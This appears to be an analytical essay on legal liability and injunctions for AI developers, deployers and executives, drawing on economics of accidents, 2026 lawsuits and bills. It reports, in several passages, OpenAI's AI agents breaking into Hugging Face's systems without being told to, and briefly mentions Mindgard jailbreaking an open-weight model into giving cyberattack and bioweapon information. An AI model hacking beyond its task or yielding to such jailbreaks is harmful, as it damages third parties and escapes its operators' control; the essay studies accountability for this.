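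He also cites the company's own statements in support of his case. OpenAI's leaders had spoken in favour of slowing down, and the motion claims that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI had also just said it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

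Even if OpenAI has already paused, an order with Florida's condition would constrain it further, because somebody independent would have to be satisfied before it could resume. Without an order, a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, perhaps because a competitor has released something better.

A federal judge had sent the case back to Florida's courts earlier in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. Florida's courts normally consider the public interest before granting a temporary injunction, so the judge may have to weigh the danger of new models against what their users would lose.

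### The nonprofits' suit

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the best they had when the suit was filed. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research into more capable ones.

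The nonprofit plaintiffs rely on the same unfair competition law as California's own suit against OpenAI. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits argue they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives this part of the case some support.

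The nonprofits also have to show that the AI companies they are suing are doing something unlawful or unfair. They quote the companies' warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors, cited by Irreplaceable Education Fund, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a day after the filing, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

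The proposed freeze would incapacitate the companies more than deter them, because no developer could avoid it by taking more care. Unlike Florida's request, the first order, as EconoTimes describes it, has no safety condition that would let development resume.

A company banned on its own can lose customers to its competitors. The freeze would prevent this among the five developers because they would all stop together, but developers outside the suit, including those in China, could still catch up and take their customers.

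A court would also have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at hacking, or it might follow safety instructions more reliably because it understands them better. An order that stopped a developer from replacing a dangerous model with a safer, more capable one could increase harm.

### Suspending part of a product

Short of a total ban, an authority can stop a company from signing up new customers, switch off one feature, require human supervision, or limit how many units the company makes. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should have a range of penalties of increasing severity. If a regulator's only penalty is drastic, companies know the regulator is unlikely to use it for anything but the worst offences.

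Suppose a full 60-day ban would cost a developer $600 million, and its managers see a 5% chance of it. Their expected loss is $30 million (0.05 × $600 million). Suspending only the model's ability to use the internet by itself would cost $1 million a day, or $60 million over the same period. If the managers think an authority would impose this suspension 80% of the time, their expected loss is $48 million (0.80 × $60 million). The suspension would deter them more than the ban, despite being the smaller penalty, because they think it is more likely to be imposed.

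A full ban is still useful as a threat. If ignoring the partial suspension raised the chance of a full ban to 50%, the developer would expect to lose another $300 million by refusing to repair the model.

The FAA used a partial restriction after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2024. It grounded similar planes for about three weeks and let them fly again once airlines had inspected them. But it limited Boeing to making 38 MAX planes a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. Airlines could use the planes they had, while Boeing lost sales until it convinced the FAA that its factories had improved. The FAA could keep the limit at 38 for 21 months partly because doing so stranded very few passengers.

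A mild first step can also leave people in danger. California halved Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 driverless cars in August 2023 after one hit a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. Halving the fleet probably reduced the number of accidents, but the remaining cars could still pull over with someone underneath them.

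A company might also put off prevention if it expects the first penalty to be a suspension that costs it little, much as it would wait for a notice under the Texas cure period. The severity of the first penalty therefore has to match the danger. If AI agents are breaking into hospital computer systems, an authority should cut off their internet access at once. It should keep the gradual approach for faults that do little harm while the developer fixes them.

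Partial suspensions suit AI models because a developer can often switch off one ability and leave the rest running. Indonesia objected to Grok's pictures, but a government that controls only its country's internet connections can block a whole service far more easily than one feature. A court or regulator with power over the developer can order it to switch off just that feature. Customers who only want help with an essay then lose nothing, and the authority has less reason to lift the suspension before someone has tested the repair.

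## Should the developer, the deployer or the user pay?

When a clinic's AI assistant recommends the wrong dose, the patient could sue the clinic, the model's developer, or both. The clinic might blame the model, and the developer might blame the clinic for connecting the model to outdated records. If the law makes a company pay when it has no cheap way to prevent such mistakes, the patient may be fully compensated without the next mistake becoming any less likely.

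### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. Liability should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, even if another party behaved worse.

Suppose 100 businesses build products on the same model. The model sometimes reveals strangers' personal details, which causes an average of $300,000 of harm through each product, or $30 million in total. The developer could prevent all of it with one change costing $2 million. Alternatively, each business could build its own filter for $100,000, or $10 million in total. If the developer is liable, it makes the $2 million change. If the businesses are liable, they build the filters, which also prevent the harm but cost $8 million more.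 If a filter cost $400,000, each business would pay for the $300,000 of harm instead of building one, so the $30 million of harm would happen even though the developer could have prevented it for $2 million.

Now suppose the danger arises only when a business connects the model to medical records in an old format, as five of the 100 businesses do. The developer can't see the records and no change to the model would help, so it would have to inspect all 100 customers at $50,000 each, or $5 million. The five businesses know what format they use and can convert their records for $100,000 each, or $500,000, so they are now the cheapest cost avoiders. A developer that had to pay for this harm might ban every medical use of its model, including the safe ones.

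Real cases also differ in who could have prevented the harm. Only OpenAI could train GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its instructions. But Rite Aid's staff, not the company that supplied its facial recognition, decided to search an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

A court may not know what each precaution would cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). The court asks which party can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the answer, then leaves the comparison to that party. This is usually the developer when the fault is in the model itself, because the developer has the test results and can change the model for everyone. It is usually the deployer when the fault is in what the model is connected to.

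### Moving the cost by contract

A mistake by the court matters less if the companies can correct it themselves. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest solution no matter whom the law made liable. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. If a fence is worth building, the rancher pays for it when he is liable for the damage, and otherwise the farmer does.

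If the law makes the 100 businesses liable in the example of the leaked details, each would rather pay the developer $20,000 towards its $2 million change than spend $100,000 on a filter. The developer could collect this by adding $20,000 to its price. But the bargain fails if negotiating costs a business more than $80,000, or if the businesses can't tell whether the developer has really made the change.

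The strangers whose details leak take no part in this bargain. If neither the developer nor the businesses had to compensate them, the companies would have no liability to bargain over, and nobody would pay for the change.

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed argued in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) that when a court doesn't know who can avoid a harm most cheaply, it should put the cost on whoever can most cheaply correct the court's mistake through a contract. A developer already has a contract with every deployer and could offer a discount to those that install a filter, while deployers usually have no contracts with each other. This is a good reason to make the developer liable first, as long as it can pass the cost on to a deployer that is better able to prevent the harm.

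Contracts can also shift the cost to a company that can do little to prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objects in its proposal *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that developers routinely push liability onto smaller businesses that can barely test or fix the model.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on whom the victim can sue. Suppose a business with $50,000 promises to reimburse the developer for any damages, and the business's product causes $10 million of harm. If the victim can sue the developer, the promise saves the developer only $50,000, so the developer still has almost as much reason to be careful. If the victim can sue only the business, $9.95 million of the damages goes unpaid.

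### A model of the AI supply chain

Even companies that already have contracts may not reach the best bargain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses game theory to study one developer that sells access to its model to several similar, competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and then the agencies compete for customers. In the main version, only the agencies lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen. Tsoy reports that making the developer liable gives similar results.

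Suppose the developer trains the model on n examples and an agency adds k examples of its own. For each unit the agency sells, accidents cost it

b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where b is how expensive accidents are, β is how quickly training reduces them, and ρ is how well the developer's examples carry over to the agency's work. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the developer's examples count for less than the agency's own. Each agency has a target for the total, and adds only what the developer has left out.

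Suppose the target is 100, there are 100 agencies, ρ is 0.5 and every example costs the same. If the developer trains on 625 examples, they count as 25 (√625), so each agency adds 75. Together the companies pay for 8,125 examples (625 + 100 × 75). If the developer trained on 2,500 examples, they would count as 50 and each agency would add 50, so the companies would pay for only 7,500 examples and the chatbots would be equally safe.

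In Tsoy's model, 2,500 is the cheapest choice for the industry as a whole. But a developer that charges a flat subscription and wins half of the gains in each negotiation would choose 625, because it pays for the training before it negotiates and each agency then pays for only half of the benefit it receives. The agencies would all gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but they negotiate separately. Charging for each word the chatbot processes, as many developers roughly do, gives the developer even less reason to invest.

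The agencies, by contrast, do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals. But stronger competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also leaves the agencies less profit to invest.

A minimum safety standard for the model can correct the developer's underinvestment in safety. As long as the agencies still add their own training, a moderate standard increases both the industry's profit and Tsoy's measure of welfare. A very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. Larger fines for accidents also lead to more safety training, but they reduce profits.

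Tsoy's analysis covers everyday mistakes rather than catastrophes and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. The analysis is therefore good evidence that a developer may do too little for the businesses that pay it, but it can't show how much more the developer should do for strangers.

### Paying for losses, for patches or for security

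The law can also make a supplier pay for users' precautions or meet a minimum standard, instead of paying for the harm. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies for software companies. Loss liability makes the company compensate users for losses from zero-day attacks, in which attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Patch liability makes it pay some or all of what users spend on installing patches. Security standards require it to reach a minimum level of security, set by the government, before release.

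Patch liability makes sense because users who don't install patches endanger other users. Suppose a shop would spend $500 of staff time on testing and installing a patch that would reduce its own expected losses by $300 and other users' by $400. The shop doesn't install the patch, although it is worth $700 in total. If the software company pays $250 of the cost, the shop spends only $250 to save $300, so it installs the patch.

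The table shows how the policies compare once the company has had time to invest in making its software more secure.

| Policy | When zero-day attacks are rare | When zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Loss liability | Can increase security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Patch liability | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost works if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
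| Security standards | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than partial patch liability, unless patching is too expensive |

In the short run, before the company can improve its software, loss liability doesn't increase welfare. Patch liability can increase it when patching is expensive and zero-day attacks are rare, or when patching is cheap and zero-day attacks are common.

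Loss liability does badly partly because the company responds by raising its price. It then has fewer users whose losses it must cover, but some people who would have benefited from the software go without it. In their shorter paper, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August and Tunca suggest that a company could share the cost of patching by giving a discount to customers who agree to install patches.

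Most AI models run on the developer's computers, so users have no patch to install, but switching to a corrected model still takes work for deployers. A bank that has spent months testing its assistant may want to keep an old, faulty version of the model rather than test everything again. If the developer paid for part of the testing, the bank might switch sooner.

The argument against loss liability is weaker when the victims are people other than the customer. A higher price is then partly useful, because it discourages customers from using an AI model when the harm to others exceeds the benefit. In August and Tunca's paper, by contrast, users suffer the losses themselves, so they already have some reason to avoid dangerous software.

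### The suppliers who stopped selling

Making suppliers pay for harm can lead them to stop selling. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied US suppliers of plastics for medical implants. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. Suppliers of silicone faced lawsuits over breast implants soon afterwards. DuPont won most of its cases but spent heavily defending them, and it and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

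Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, whose makers depended less on these suppliers. After 1990, implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers did not patent significantly fewer new plastics. The lawsuits therefore seem to have slowed innovation mainly among the suppliers' customers. We can't tell from the study whether patients were worse off overall, because some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous.

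Suppliers could easily give up the implant market because it was a tiny part of their business. If a company earns $100,000 a year from selling plastic for implants but expects to spend $1 million a year on lawyers, it stops selling, even if it expects to win every case.

Selling access to models is a much larger part of an AI developer's business than selling implant materials was of DuPont's, so a developer is unlikely to stop altogether, but it might drop one group of customers. A developer that earns billions from programmers and office workers could refuse to sell to makers of surgical software for the same reason that DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. Those customers might struggle to find another supplier because a few companies supply most of the models in use.

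An AI developer also has much more control over safety than DuPont had. DuPont made a general-purpose plastic, and Vitek decided to use it in jaw implants. By Calabresi's test, the patients who sued DuPont should have been suing Vitek, but Vitek had no money left. An AI developer decides how its model behaves, so it is often the right defendant. The developer is more like DuPont when a customer uses a sound model in a dangerous product.

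Under a law Congress passed in 1998, suppliers of implant materials are generally liable only if they also made or sold the implant, or if their material did not meet the buyer's specifications. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer whose model does what the developer promised, but it would need to cover dangerous behaviour that no specification mentions.

### When two companies share the blame

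Many accidents involve mistakes by both the developer and the deployer. Suppose a model gives a dangerous instruction, the deployer ignores the warnings, and a patient suffers $1 million of harm. A court finds the developer 30% responsible and the deployer 70%, but the deployer has only $100,000.

If each company is liable only for its own share, the patient receives $300,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the deployer, and loses the other $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from either company, which can then try to recover the other's share. If the developer paid the patient and recovered $100,000 from the deployer, it would have paid $900,000 overall.

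This rule gives a developer a reason to care who its customers are. The developer could require deployers to carry insurance, check how they plan to use the model, or refuse to supply careless ones. The rule does little to deter the deployer, which loses its $100,000 either way. It could also make developers avoid small customers, much as plastics suppliers avoided implant makers, because a developer that supplies a company with no money effectively takes over that company's share of the liability.

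### Harm that a user chooses to cause

If a user asks an agent to break into a neighbour's computer, the user should pay by Calabresi's test, because they could have prevented the harm at no cost by not asking. But the user may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money. The developer is then the next best choice, if it could have noticed and refused the request at a reasonable cost.

An ordinary user, by contrast, can't be expected to foresee that an agent asked to book a hotel will break into the hotel's server. The user can't examine the model or see most of what the agent does, and making the user pay would mostly discourage people from using agents at all.

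Users can still take some precautions, such as not giving an agent a bank password it doesn't need. The law can require these precautions without making users responsible for everything an agent does.

### The proposals of 2026

American law doesn't clearly say who should pay when an agent breaks into a computer on its own. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that under the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider charges under the law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI, replied that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim it didn't know what its agents might do.

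The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that no one might be liable if an agent did something that would be a crime for a human.

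Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes how it would change the hacking law. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator, the person or business running the agent, would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

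OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case. It could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would have been over whether its precautions were reasonable, much as in California's lawsuit.

The bill treats careless operators more leniently than careless developers. A business that gave an agent far more access than it needed, without thinking about the danger, might escape liability under the bill because it didn't know what would happen. Yet limiting the agent's access may have been the easiest way to prevent the attack. A victim could still try an ordinary negligence claim.

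Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act six days later. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft is therefore closer to strict liability than Hawley and Murphy's bill.

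One of the Future of Life Institute's two model bills for American states, on product liability, would treat the most powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It covers general-purpose models trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations that could cause death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Courts would judge whether a model was defective by looking at its testing, its security and how well people could control it. Some courts are already moving towards treating AI as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead.

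The second bill, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would impose strict liability on developers for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

| Proposal | Defendant | Standard of fault | Contracts that shift liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer | No reasonable precautions, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | No rule reported |
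| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator | Knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage | No rule reported |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Liable despite reasonable care | No rule reported |
| Institute's product liability bill | Developer; distributors and deployers can share liability | A defective product | Void if they move a developer's liability to another business |
| Institute's strict liability bill | Developer | None needed for catastrophic harm | Criticised in the bill's findings |

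Without a special rule, a developer could pay a victim under the CLAIM Act and then recover the money from a deployer that had promised to reimburse it. This would be useful if the deployer had caused the problem and could have prevented it cheaply, but it would undermine the Act if the fault was in the model and the deployer had signed a standard contract without understanding the risk.

The Institute's product liability bill prevents that abuse, but it may also prevent some good bargains. A hospital that insists on connecting a model to its old records might reasonably agree to pay for any resulting mistakes in return for a lower price. The bill partly makes up for this by letting courts divide liability by each company's contribution to the harm. A narrower rule could ban these contracts only when the deployer can't test for the danger or couldn't afford to pay.

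The Institute's summary is also unclear about deployers' liability. It says that only the developers of the most powerful models are liable, then says that distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable. A small business that relied on the first statement could assume it is exempt when it may not be.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it, according to a summary by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Otherwise, the deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. The victim could still sue the deployer if the developer had gone bankrupt or was out of reach abroad.

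### The argument over strict liability

Supporters of strict liability point out that a victim can rarely show what a developer did wrong, because the evidence about a model's training and testing is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its case for the strict liability bill, calls proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" and compares advanced AI to other extremely dangerous activities, such as blasting, that are already subject to strict liability. "Impossible" is an exaggeration, since victims can obtain internal documents through a lawsuit, but this is slow and expensive.

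Strict liability also leaves the court less to decide. A jury in a negligence case might have to decide in 2029 which precautions were reasonable in 2026, when the technology was changing every few months. Under strict liability, the developer decides which precautions are worth taking and pays if it gets this wrong. It also has a reason to hold back a model that would be too dangerous even with reasonable precautions. The victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm.

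Critics worry that developers might stop publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they had to pay for whatever people did with the copies. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent, 葉 reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

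Developers can't control copies of a model once they publish its weights, so they should take more care before publishing, but this doesn't justify exempting them from liability. The critics have a better argument, which is that the developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only a small share of the benefit. Suppose an open-weight model is worth $500 million to people who use it for free, causes $100 million of harm and earns its developer $20 million. Publishing it benefits society by $400 million, but under strict liability the developer would keep it private to avoid losing $80 million. If the model caused $600 million of harm, strict liability would rightly stop the release, whereas a negligence rule might not.

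One compromise is to excuse developers when somebody else has changed the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of its product liability bill, the bill would do this if the change was substantial and unforeseeable. Criminals are well known to strip out models' safeguards, so a developer could rarely claim that such a change was unforeseeable. But the statement of purpose in the full bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) omits the requirement that the change be unforeseeable. If courts followed that wording, a developer could publish a dangerous model and escape liability once a criminal had substantially altered it.

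The objection that liability slows innovation is stronger against the cost of litigation than against the cost of compensating victims. Liability is meant to slow down a product that earns less than the harm it does to strangers. But DuPont left the implant business largely because of the cost of defending lawsuits it won. Strict liability removes the dispute over whether the defendant was careful enough, which should make each case cheaper, but it may also attract more cases, including ones where the model didn't cause the harm.

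Exempting smaller models, as the Institute does, protects start-ups and university researchers. But the limit of 10²⁶ operations will become less reliable, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In a few years, a model below the limit could be more dangerous than one above it today.

The remaining objection is that deployers will become careless if the developer always pays. Suppose a clinic could have a nurse check its AI assistant's advice for $60,000 a year. This would cut the chance of a $1 million accident from 30% to 20%, preventing $100,000 of harm on average. If the developer pays for any accident, the clinic saves $60,000 by skipping the check.

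Making the clinic pay a fixed share doesn't necessarily help. With a 40% share, the check would save the clinic only $40,000 (0.40 × 0.10 × $1 million), which is less than the nurse costs, so the clinic would still skip it. If the clinic instead pays 40% only when it skipped the check, skipping it would cost $120,000 on average (0.40 × 0.30 × $1 million), twice the price of the nurse. The clinic would then hire the nurse, and the developer would pay for any accidents that still happen, so the developer would keep its full incentive to improve the model. This works only if a court can find out whether the nurse checked the advice, which is much easier than finding out whether a developer trained its model carefully enough.

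## Should executives be personally liable?

When a court fines a company, its shareholders lose the money. The manager who launched the product too early may already have spent the bonus and taken a job elsewhere. Making a developer liable therefore gives the company a reason to prevent harm, but may not give one to the people who run it.

### The manager's own calculation

In the earlier example, a developer could spend $20 million on better isolation and cut the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. If it had to pay for all the harm, the work would save it $41.2 million on average, for a net gain of $21.2 million. Now suppose the decision belongs to a product manager who gets a $1 million bonus if the model launches this quarter, and the isolation work would make her miss the date. If there is an incident, she will lose her job and $3 million in future pay. Skipping the work costs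 her $240,000 on average (0.08 × $3 million) but earns her the bonus, so she skips it and is $760,000 better off on average.

Giving her a few shares barely helps. If she owned 0.1% of the company, she would bear only $21,200 of its $21.2 million loss. A founder with 10% would bear $2.1 million and would do the work.

The legal scholar John Coffee described this conflict in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). In his example, a crime carries a 40% risk of being caught, which is too high for the company. But a middle manager may commit it anyway if he has a 50% chance of being fired for obeying the law and missing his profit target. Coffee blamed the way large companies work, where senior executives demand, say, 15% more profit from a division and leave the method to its managers. The executives can then apply pressure without learning what it leads to. Engineers may also grow so attached to a project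 that they suppress bad safety results.

A larger fine on the company doesn't always solve this. When a crime is rarely caught, the fine needed to deter it can be more than the company has, which Coffee called the "deterrence trap". Severe fines also hurt shareholders who had no part in the crime. Coffee still wanted prosecutors to pursue both the company and the individuals, partly because they can use the same evidence against both and each defendant has a reason to testify against the other.

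### When a personal penalty adds something

A company that has to pay for accidents can discipline its own staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state may still have reason to punish employees, because a company can't take much from them. It can dismiss an employee, but he may find another job, and if it sues him, it can recover no more than he owns.

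In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut its probability from 4% to 1% by taking $2,000 worth of care, which prevents $15,000 of harm on average. The most the company can do after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,300. Being careful would therefore save him only $970 on average (0.03 × $32,300), less than the $2,000 it costs, so he isn't careful. If the state could also fine him $100,000, being careful would save him about $4,000 on average, and he would do it.

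The company gains as well. It must pay higher wages to someone who risks a fine, but it pays for fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's damages to $400,000, so that the fine and the damages together equal the harm. When the company is certain to be held liable, they find no benefit in making it pay more than the harm, since it is already doing what it can to control its staff.

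One proposal would hold the company strictly liable and the employee liable only for negligence. An employee who can avoid a penalty by being careful has a stronger reason to be careful than one who is punished after every accident. The threat of prison can then deter carelessness without anyone going to prison, as long as courts judge correctly who was careful.

### Four ways to reach an individual

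The law already has several ways to penalise the people in charge. They differ mostly in what the authorities have to prove.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What the authorities must prove | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | Officers with authority over the violation, mainly in food, drugs and pollution | The company broke the law, and the officer could have prevented or corrected it | For a first food or drug offence, up to a year in prison |
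| Signed certification of accounts, under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies | The executive knew the signed statement was false | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Recovery of pay, under US stock exchange rules | Executives of listed companies | The company had to correct its accounts, and the errors had increased the executive's pay | Loss of the excess pay from the previous three years |
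| UK Senior Managers Regime | Senior managers of banks and other financial companies | The company broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | A fine or a ban from the industry |

The American doctrine for officers reaches furthest, because prosecutors don't have to show that the officer knew about the violation. John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him, and found more when they returned. Park said he had left the matter to dependable staff. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined $250. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, the egg producer Jack DeCoster and his son each received three months in prison, though prosecutors accepted that the men had not known the eggs were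 contaminated. An officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation. Prosecutors bring so few of these cases that their effect on other companies is hard to measure.

Certification is much harder to enforce. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged with falsely certifying accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. Researchers have mostly evaluated certification by its effect on share prices. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors barely reacted when executives of large American companies first certified their accounts in 2002, while Hirtle (2006) found that bank shares rose. Neither result shows whether executives checked the accounts more carefully before signing.

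Rules on recovering executives' pay require no proof of fault, but they apply to accounting errors, so an AI model's attack on a hospital wouldn't trigger them. Chan, Chen and colleagues studied companies that had adopted such policies voluntarily. Afterwards, these companies had to correct their accounts less often, but their managers also began to raise short-term profits in ways the policies didn't cover, such as cutting research.

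Recovering the bonus wouldn't change the product manager's decision either. If she had to return it after an incident, launching early would cost her another $100,000 on average (0.10 × $1 million), and she would still be $660,000 ahead. The developer could solve the problem more cheaply by paying the bonus only once the isolation work was finished.

### Britain's senior managers

The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament removed that requirement in May 2016, so the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

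A failure at the bank TSB resembles one that could happen at an AI developer. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready for the move. His fine was much smaller than the bank's, but he had to pay it himself.

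In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group of firms outside the regime. Clear responsibilities may well make managers ask more questions, but nobody has shown how much misconduct this prevents.

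### Larger fines and fewer prosecutions

American prosecutors moved away from charging individuals during the 2000s and 2010s. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) reports that corporate fines grew for most of two decades, while prosecutions of companies fell by 29% between 2004 and 2014. When companies settled through deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements, prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of cases, and most of them were junior. Fewer than a third of those charged went to prison.

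The US government doesn't measure corporate crime as it measures burglary, so Lund and Sarin used three kinds of report as substitutes:

- banks' reports of suspicious transactions involving their own insiders, from 2012 to 2019
- customers' complaints to the federal consumer finance agency, from 2014 to 2019
- tips from whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, from 2011 to 2018

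All three rose. Customers' complaints rose in every category except mortgages, where they fell after July 2016. Lund and Sarin also found more repeat offending by public companies. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders and paid fines about twice as high, but their fines were smaller relative to company size.

These trends fit the view that fines alone deter too little, but they can't prove it, because reports can rise even when misconduct falls. If the number of frauds fell from 100,000 to 80,000 while the share reported rose from 10% to 15%, reports would increase from 10,000 to 12,000. The share reported could easily have risen, because banks were under closer scrutiny after the 2008 financial crisis, the consumer agency was new, and whistleblowers were learning that they could earn large rewards. Lund and Sarin acknowledge these problems but reply that the trends differed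 across categories, which a general increase in reporting wouldn't explain. However, reporting may have increased more for some kinds of misconduct than for others.

Even a real increase could have several causes, because fines, settlements, individual prosecutions and the economy all changed over the same years. The study has no comparison group of companies whose executives continued to face prosecution when others did not. Lund and Sarin therefore recommend that the government start measuring corporate crime, and that it pursue guilty individuals if better data confirm their results.

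### When nobody ordered the break-in

Serious crimes usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about the attack to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Johnson, Ohm said the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

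If OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged both them and the company, which can be liable for crimes its staff commit at work. An AI agent isn't an employee, so there is no person whose intent the law can attribute to OpenAI. The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that even the parts of American hacking law that deal with carelessness only cover people who enter a computer intentionally and then damage it recklessly or by accident.

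*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that he also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law. Both ideas would help victims recover money from companies but would do less to make managers personally liable. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met Ohm's conditions for strict liability unless a court counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

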